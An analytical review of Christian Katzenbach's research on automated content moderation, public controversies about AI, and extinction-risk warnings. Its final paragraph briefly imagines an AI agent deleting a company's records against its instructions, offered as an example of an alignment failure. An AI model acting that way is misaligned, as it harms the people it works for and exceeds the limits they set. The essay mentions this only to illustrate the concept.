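Dergacheva and Katzenbach say they make no claims about causation, but they also call Germany's earlier law the most plausible explanation for the gap. The data don't seem strong enough to support that. The videos could have disappeared at any time over three years, and the law was in force for less than a third of that period in Germany and about seven months in France. The study has no earlier comparison to show whether the gap already existed. It also infers copyright removals from genre, so Germany's share would be higher if the German sample simply had more music and entertainment. In the diversity result, some of the rise in concentration could come from relabelling, because YouTube dropped the categories for gaming, films, sports and television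 between the two measurements, though this would have affected both countries.

The finding about labels is much firmer and is good evidence for the 2020 paper's warning about opacity. Anyone who relied on YouTube's stated reasons would have found almost no copyright removals.

Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17*, a blog post from June 2024, concludes that overblocking is real but fairly marginal, and that the directive did not make platforms use automated detection more widely. Most of its evidence comes from YouTube's own copyright reports. YouTube reversed more than 2.2 million copyright actions in the first half of 2021 after users disputed them, but most users never dispute a claim, so the reports leave out undisputed errors. Dergacheva and Katzenbach count removals without knowing which were wrong, so their study can't settle the disagreement either.

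### The human fix

Automated systems also depend on people whom the companies rarely mention. In *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges*, Katzenbach, Pentzold and Viejo Otero (2024) call these people's work the "human fix". They studied supermarket self-checkouts and content moderation, two otherwise dissimilar systems that both need people to keep stepping in to make them work. For the moderation study, they interviewed seven moderators in 2021 and 2022, held a focus group and attended a social event.

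The moderators solved problems together. One, from Spain, didn't know much Latin American slang and asked colleagues in the same open-plan office. Their employers paid the minimum wage and treated such knowledge as nothing special, and one moderator said that "to get in, you need nothing" except the language. Another said that AI had made the decisions during the pandemic closures. This moderator came back to a huge pile of complaints from users who didn't understand the removals, and thought the users were right.

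Katzenbach and colleagues conclude that the human fix is permanent, because a post doesn't contain its context or the user's intention. The interviews are good evidence of what people added to the systems of 2021 and 2022, but they can't show that no later system could do the same work. Moderators also have an interest in believing that they are irreplaceable. Katzenbach and colleagues concede that their observations may come from a temporary stage of the technology.

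### Language models and the retreat from moderation

That stage may already be ending. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective, one of the four examples in the 2020 typology. It cites evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a separate tool. Large language models can apply a rule written in ordinary words and take a whole conversation into account, so they depend less on thousands of labelled examples.

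Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that by June 2026 AI did about half of Meta's content review. The company wanted to raise this share above 90 per cent for some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

The results are in dispute. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees who spoke to the *Guardian* called the change a "mess" and said that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because average performance can improve while performance on the hardest cases and in smaller languages gets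 worse. Meta would have to publish error rates by language to settle the dispute.

If Meta's figures are right, its model now moderates ordinary posts better than human moderators do, so the strong version of the human fix, in which people correct the machine, is wrong for those posts. A weaker version holds up because, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), Meta trained the model on human moderators' decisions. The system therefore still uses their knowledge, even where their jobs have gone.

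These events also test the argument of *AI will fix this* that talk of responsibility and fear of liability drove automation. If so, automation should have slowed when that pressure eased in the United States. In November 2025, in ZeMKI's *Christian Katzenbach on ChatGPT and rule-based control of AI* (2025), Katzenbach described a backlash after Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter and Donald Trump's return to office, in which critics again called moderation censorship and companies dropped fact-checking. Yet Meta automated faster. Insiders expected this to save billions of dollars a year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report. Lower costs and better models now seem to be reason enough to automate, although outside pressure may still explain why companies started, and European liability rules still apply.

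The backlash also counts against the fear that automation would take moderation out of politics, because moderation became more automated and more politically contested at the same time.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. YouTube submitted more than 946,000 decisions about intellectual property in the 30 days before 27 July 2024, more than any other large platform, as Dergacheva and Katzenbach report in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD*. They find the database very useful on copyright but "rather useless" on hate speech and misinformation. Like the Christchurch figures, its counts of decisions don't show how many were mistaken.

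In his November 2025 comments, Katzenbach extended the concern to chatbots, which many people now use in place of search engines. Chatbots return one answer instead of a list of sources, and users can hardly judge how reliable it is. He added that researchers find it virtually impossible to systematically collect data on misinformation and bias in these answers, and concluded that the EU's digital rules are needed more than ever. The point about research seems too strong, since anyone can put the same thousand questions to several chatbots and compare the replies. But researchers can't see what millions of users ask and are told in private. Rules about removed posts don't help much with that, because when a chatbot gives a misleading answer, there is no removal to report or appeal.

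### The argument from scale

The best defence of automated moderation is that nothing else can cope with the volume. Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional lawyers, describes it as the only feasible way to monitor platforms with millions or billions of users. Gorwa and colleagues partly accept this, writing that algorithmic moderation "is here to stay" and has become necessary to meet public expectations of platforms. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, points out that the scale results from Meta's own decisions to grow. That is a fair reply about who is to blame, but it doesn't help with moderating the posts that arrive today.

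Scale explains why a machine has to check posts first, but not why it should delete a doubtful post when it could flag it, or why companies keep their lists of banned material secret. Scale doesn't rule out human review of appeals either, since there are far fewer appeals than original decisions. Appeals are still numerous, judging by YouTube's 2.2 million reversals in six months, and Verfassungsblog warns that requiring people to review every complaint under the Digital Services Act could take an enormous amount of labour. EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals anyway. At Meta they usually do, according to 凤凰网科技, but employees told the *Guardian* that since the cuts users have found it much harder to reach anyone who can help.

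## Public disputes about AI and who defines them

Journalists, activists and researchers have disputed governments' and companies' accounts of AI for years. Katzenbach led the German part of Shaping 21st Century AI, a project that studied these disputes. It ran from February 2021 to January 2024 in Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Canada, with a grant of €1.7 million, according to HIIG's web page for the project. The teams examined debates in the media, in policy and in research from 2012 on, as deep learning became the dominant method in AI.

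The project's subtitle, "Controversies and Closure", comes from science and technology studies. A controversy is a public dispute over what a technology means and what is wrong with it. Closure comes when the dispute ends and most people take one view for granted. A dispute can close on a small question and leave a larger one open. In 2015 Britain's National Health Service (NHS) began sharing patient data with DeepMind, Google's AI company, without following the existing standards for such agreements. The data regulator ruled in 2017 that the NHS, not DeepMind, was at fault. That answered the legal question, but people still disagree about whether private companies should profit from public data at all.

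*Shaping 21st Century AI*, the final report published by the German Research Foundation (DFG), describes three trends. Early debates were mostly economic, and the media treated AI as a business opportunity more than as a subject of dispute. A debate about "AI and society" then developed around particular uses, such as facial recognition and predictive analytics in the public sector. When generative AI arrived near the end of the study, technology companies themselves began to use the language of controversy "strategically" and presented themselves as central even to the criticism of AI. The third trend is the least certain, because the project had little time to observe it and because the report's word "strategically" is a claim about motives, which public statements rarely reveal.

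### How AI became normal in German policy

In *Situating AI policy* (2024), Liebig, Jobin, Katzenbach and a fourth co-author asked which disputes about AI German policymakers had taken up. They analysed the content of policy documents and interviewed experts, and found that the federal government came to AI late but then built strong institutions for it. These institutions mainly funded research and supported industry, and gave much less attention to inequality, discrimination or the economic power behind AI.

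The authors conclude that German policy avoids controversy by normalizing AI. Officials assume that AI will enter every sector of society, and they handle the questions it raises through existing routines and institutions. This is nearly the opposite of reflexive coordination, because officials fit the new subject into those routines before much argument can start.

"Evading" may be too strong a word, since a ministry doing its usual work would produce the same documents. Officials may also have left discrimination to equality and data protection law, which a study of AI policy could easily miss. Documents record what a government settled on, but few of the objections that people raised in meetings and then dropped. The interviews can fill part of that gap, although people who took part in a decision have reasons to remember it as sensible.

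### What experts found controversial

In autumn 2021, the project's British team invited UK-based experts in AI and society to name the most important AI disputes of the previous ten years, including any that others had overlooked. Facial recognition came up most often, according to the team's workshop report, *Shifting AI controversies* (Shaping AI, 2023). But many answers concerned how AI is built and funded: opaque systems, data taken without consent, exploited workers and corporate control of research. Respondents also named GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, a year before ChatGPT came out.

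The team then studied English-language Twitter conversations about five of these disputes.

| Dispute | Main topics on Twitter | Most prominent participants |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, software that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending | Bias, racism, transparency | Media, activists |
| The NHS and DeepMind | Data protection, consent, the purpose of sharing | Activists, professions |
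| Predicting sexual orientation from photographs | Harm, validity, pseudoscience | Researchers, activists |
| Whether machine learning can lead to general intelligence | Human and machine learning, the limits of deep learning | Technology industry, researchers |
| Large language models | Corporate research culture, women in technology, environmental cost | Technology industry, researchers |

Policymakers were prominent only in the dispute about the NHS. Researchers were very visible, but this is less informative because the team had picked these five disputes for the amount of research that respondents associated with them. The team would have been unlikely to pick a dispute among warehouse workers or benefit claimants that had no research papers about it.

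In March 2023, about 35 people from science, government, industry, activism and the arts met in London to judge the five disputes. *The Shape-Shifter*, by Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, describes the method they used as a way to evaluate controversies through design and physical materials. Small groups worked through a dossier on each dispute, drew its "shape" on a grid, and later used plasticine to model the kind of dispute they would prefer to have.

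The group that discussed COMPAS rated the problem as both easy and hard to solve. A technician could see the bias as fixable with a better-fitting model or more data. The group thought the software reflected much wider inequality in American justice, which no better model would remove. It therefore matters who defines the dispute, because under the technician's definition a new version of the software could end the dispute.

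In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026), again including Katzenbach, report on the consultation in all four countries. The consultation ran from 2021 to 2023 and covered disputes from 2012 to 2022. They looked at which topics respondents connected with which technologies or incidents, and found two patterns.

The older pattern consists of "AI frictions", problems that arise when someone uses an AI system in a particular place, such as an image recognition system failing for some people. The authors call these controversies deep because they had lasting connections to a few topics, and call disputes over generative AI wide because they had thin connections to a great many. They describe the shift from deep to wide controversies as a watershed in public debate.

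They prefer deep disputes on democratic grounds. A deep dispute usually affects an organised group that can show what it stands to lose, such as patients whose records a hospital has shared. A wide dispute affects everyone a little, and the general public finds it harder to hold a particular company or ministry to account.

The consultation is good evidence of what these experts noticed, but it is less certain that ChatGPT marked a watershed. The British round took place in 2021, so answers about ChatGPT must have come from later rounds, and some of the contrast between early and late answers may be a contrast between countries. The controversy around ChatGPT could also have been wide because the technology was new. ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of the study period, when few people had used it long enough for a specific problem to develop. In his Berlin lecture of July 2026, Katzenbach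 discussed disputes over copyright, creative work and mental health. These disputes have identifiable parties, which suggests that generative AI is acquiring deep controversies of its own.

Self-selection is harder to correct for. The organisers approached people who work on AI and society, and those with a grievance to report had the most reason to reply. Their answers can't show how common each problem is, or which problems engineers, officials or ordinary users would have named.

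### Who gets heard

From 2021 to 2025, Katzenbach led a second project, with partners in Zurich, that compared China, Germany and the United States. According to ZeMKI's *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence*, it studied how people in each country perceive AI and which groups and public forums shape those perceptions. Explaining his reason for this research in the University of Bremen's *Who Shapes the Discussion on AI*, Katzenbach called it a grave misunderstanding to think that technology drives events while politics and public debate only react. In his view, the public's perception of a technology helps to determine how far politicians limit it and how it develops in practice.

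The team identified the hundred most influential Twitter accounts on AI in Germany and in the United States. In 2012, a relatively large number of them belonged to private individuals. Businesses then became more prominent, and politicians and non-governmental organisations joined them from about 2019. Businesses were more prominent in the United States throughout, which Katzenbach attributes partly to the number of AI companies based there.

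This fits the first two trends of the Shaping AI project fairly well, although the two studies share a leader and some of their researchers. It doesn't bear on the third, because most of the period studied came before ChatGPT. An account's influence on Twitter is also a poor measure of influence on policy, since a lobbyist who talks to a minister in private won't appear in the data.

Interviews can capture some of what is missing from Twitter. Katzenbach and two colleagues on the project interviewed 40 people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society. In all three countries they found the idea of an AI race and a fear of being left behind. The same idea appears throughout the national strategies, but it is evidently more than a phrase officials put in documents.

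Interviewees also raised doubts that official texts leave out. Some Chinese interviewees complained that the industry is impatient and chases whatever the state or investors want that year, and they worried about access to chips. Americans in the industry said they talk about "AI" in public but name particular kinds of model at work. One German interviewee pointed out that large companies support regulation partly because they can afford to comply with it.

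In Germany and the United States, many interviewees outside government wanted people to see AI as a tool under human control, a sober alternative to both utopia and catastrophe. One American compared AI to a hammer, which does nothing by itself. The comparison is a useful reminder that people are responsible for how they use AI, but it no longer describes the technology well, because it explains less as systems carry out more of a task by themselves. Levent Alpöge found the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and by his account Claude did much of the work near the end.

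The three sets of interviews are not equivalent, because the Chinese set has no journalists or non-governmental organisations. China has few independent groups of that kind, and the journalists the team approached declined. The apparent agreement between Chinese companies and the party may therefore partly reflect who was able to speak. Interviewees elsewhere often held views that differed from their employer's, and with only 40 people across three countries and five sectors, one person may represent a whole group.

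### Disputes that strengthen the experts

Scholars of science and technology have often welcomed controversies because public disagreement among experts shows other people that the facts are not settled and that the choices involve values, which gives them an opening to take part. In a 2025 editorial, Marres, Katzenbach, Munk and Jobin argue that AI disputes often reassert the authority of experts instead. Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), a University of Fribourg announcement, summarises their point as a warning that controversy can limit participation as well as widen it.

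How a dispute is defined affects who seems qualified to take part. If the question is what a model will be able to do in five years, the people who build models seem best placed to answer, and everyone else is left to listen. But pupils, parents and teachers know things that engineers don't about whether a school should scan pupils' faces. The editorial's subtitle is "The controversy is not the situation", and its four editors want researchers to connect public disputes with the frictions and political tensions that those disputes may amplify or conceal.

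*Beyond artificial intelligence controversies* (Munk, Jacomy and colleagues, 2024), another article in the same special issue, suggests that better-informed journalism would not solve the problem. It finds that the scientific literature rarely describes algorithms as a cause of problems and, when it does, usually proposes another algorithm as the solution. Munk and colleagues conclude that coverage closer to the science would be less sensational and more attentive to specific situations, but would probably not present AI as especially controversial.

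This partly supports the editorial. But scientists may describe few problems because they write most papers to solve a technical task, so the finding may reflect the papers' purpose as well as the scientists' beliefs.

The preprint *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* makes a different criticism of this line of research. Marres and others have called AI a "super-controversy" because disputes about it connect technical claims to local troubles and to large questions such as inequality and corporate power. The preprint objects that researchers who try to draw out such disputes still expect people to offer articulate criticism and become lay experts, so someone who merely resents AI or distrusts its promoters doesn't count as taking part. This objection has some force against the Shaping AI consultation, which sought to widen the debate by asking experts, though it defined "expert"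 broadly.

### Extinction warnings

The argument about authority matters most for the claim that AI could kill everyone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Graphic News reported in *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

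The Shaping AI project held its closing conference in Berlin in January 2024. In HIIG's *Call for Interventions and Contributions* (2023), the organisers wrote that AI companies and scientists had come to dominate discussion of AI's dangers as well as its benefits. They feared that this would further marginalise activists, social scientists, critical journalists and artists, and asked whether "AI panic" was distracting people from relevant concerns.

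Katzenbach hosted and introduced the conference's evening panel, and Marres moderated it. In the announcement, HIIG's *Not my Existential Risk!*, the organisers credit activists, journalists and researchers with putting discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers on the public agenda. They then ask whether the harms in the extinction warnings should take priority, and the title strongly suggests that their answer is no. The announced speakers came from civil liberties work, journalism, academia and AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions. None came from an organisation that works on extinction risk. The organisers' texts are unsigned and can't be quoted as Katzenbach's considered view, although he was on the team.

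The worry behind them is reasonable. A company that defines the danger is well placed to define the remedy, and may present itself as the only developer careful enough to be trusted. Warnings about future systems can also make the faults of present ones look minor. AlgorithmWatch, which helped organise the panel, adds in a position paper that many leading proponents of AI treat superintelligence as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach made the same complaint about national strategies.

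The case on the other side is stronger than the call for contributions suggests, partly because many of the people who issue these warnings don't work for AI companies. The call lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, among technologists and industry-based scientists, but Hinton had left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent signatory, is a university professor in Montreal. Karl von Wendt, a novelist and activist who doesn't sell AI models, discussed AI escaping human control in an interview with Reinhard Heil, who studies the effects of technology in Karlsruhe.

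The measures that campaigners have proposed would also burden the companies. A pause in training would have delayed their products. SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would have required safety tests and made large developers legally liable. These proposals make it hard to explain the warnings as a way of avoiding regulation. They don't prove good faith, though, because established companies might still gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, as the German interviewee suspected.

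Who voices a risk does not determine whether it is real. If engineers at a chemical plant say that a tank may explode, their employer's market share is not evidence about the pressure in the tank. The engineers have interests, but they can also read the gauges. A sociologist can show that they get more attention than the neighbours, and that this is unfair, without showing that the tank is safe.

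If the risk of extinction is real, it also affects which concerns should come first. Risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability, so even a small chance of extinction would weigh heavily. Extinction would also affect the people who suffer from biased software. Governments can address both concerns, since the transparency and limits on corporate power that the London workshop wanted for present harms would also help outsiders detect dangerous systems. None of the project's studies described here measured whether one concern draws attention and budgets away from the other, as the organisers fear.

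Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) tried to assess the warnings themselves, in a review that did not involve Katzenbach. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, including calculations of tipping points and talk of machine consciousness. Human-IST (2026) adds in its summary that computer scientists and some analytical philosophers dominate this literature. Bareis and colleagues recommend looking less at the worst possible outcome and more at how AI is embedded in society now.

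Their criticism of particular papers may well be fair, but their sample limits what it shows about the risk. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and left out preprints, books and blogs, where most of the debate takes place according to earlier research they cite. They also hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. If so, confidently dismissing the risk needs as much support as confidently warning of it. Plausibility can also change. The idea that AI might outperform experts at difficult intellectual work was speculative when many of these papers came out, and in mathematics it has since happened. That doesn't show that people would lose control of such systems, but it removes one common reason for not considering the possibility.

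### Katzenbach on AI safety and alignment

Katzenbach has published a good deal on who talks about AI's dangers, but very little on the dangers of losing control of AI. The publication lists of his two projects include no study of alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The closest title is an article with Paolo Bory and Simone Natale on "strong and weak AI narratives", which offers a framework for analysing stories about AI.

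Speaking for himself, Katzenbach focuses on misinformation, bias, opaque decisions and the power of platforms. In a 2019 interview he doubted that AI could deliver human-like intelligence, which might have given him a reason to set extinction aside, but he did not draw that conclusion. The claim that companies use talk of danger strategically comes from the project's final report, and the claim that AI disputes reassert expert authority comes from all four editors, but neither implies that the danger is imaginary.

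His concepts don't require that either. If an AI agent deleted a company's records against its instructions, that would be both a failure of alignment and an AI friction in Poletti and colleagues' sense, with a place, a victim and a developer who could be asked to explain. Cases like this would give people outside the laboratories something specific to argue about, which is what Katzenbach and his co-authors value in deep controversies.
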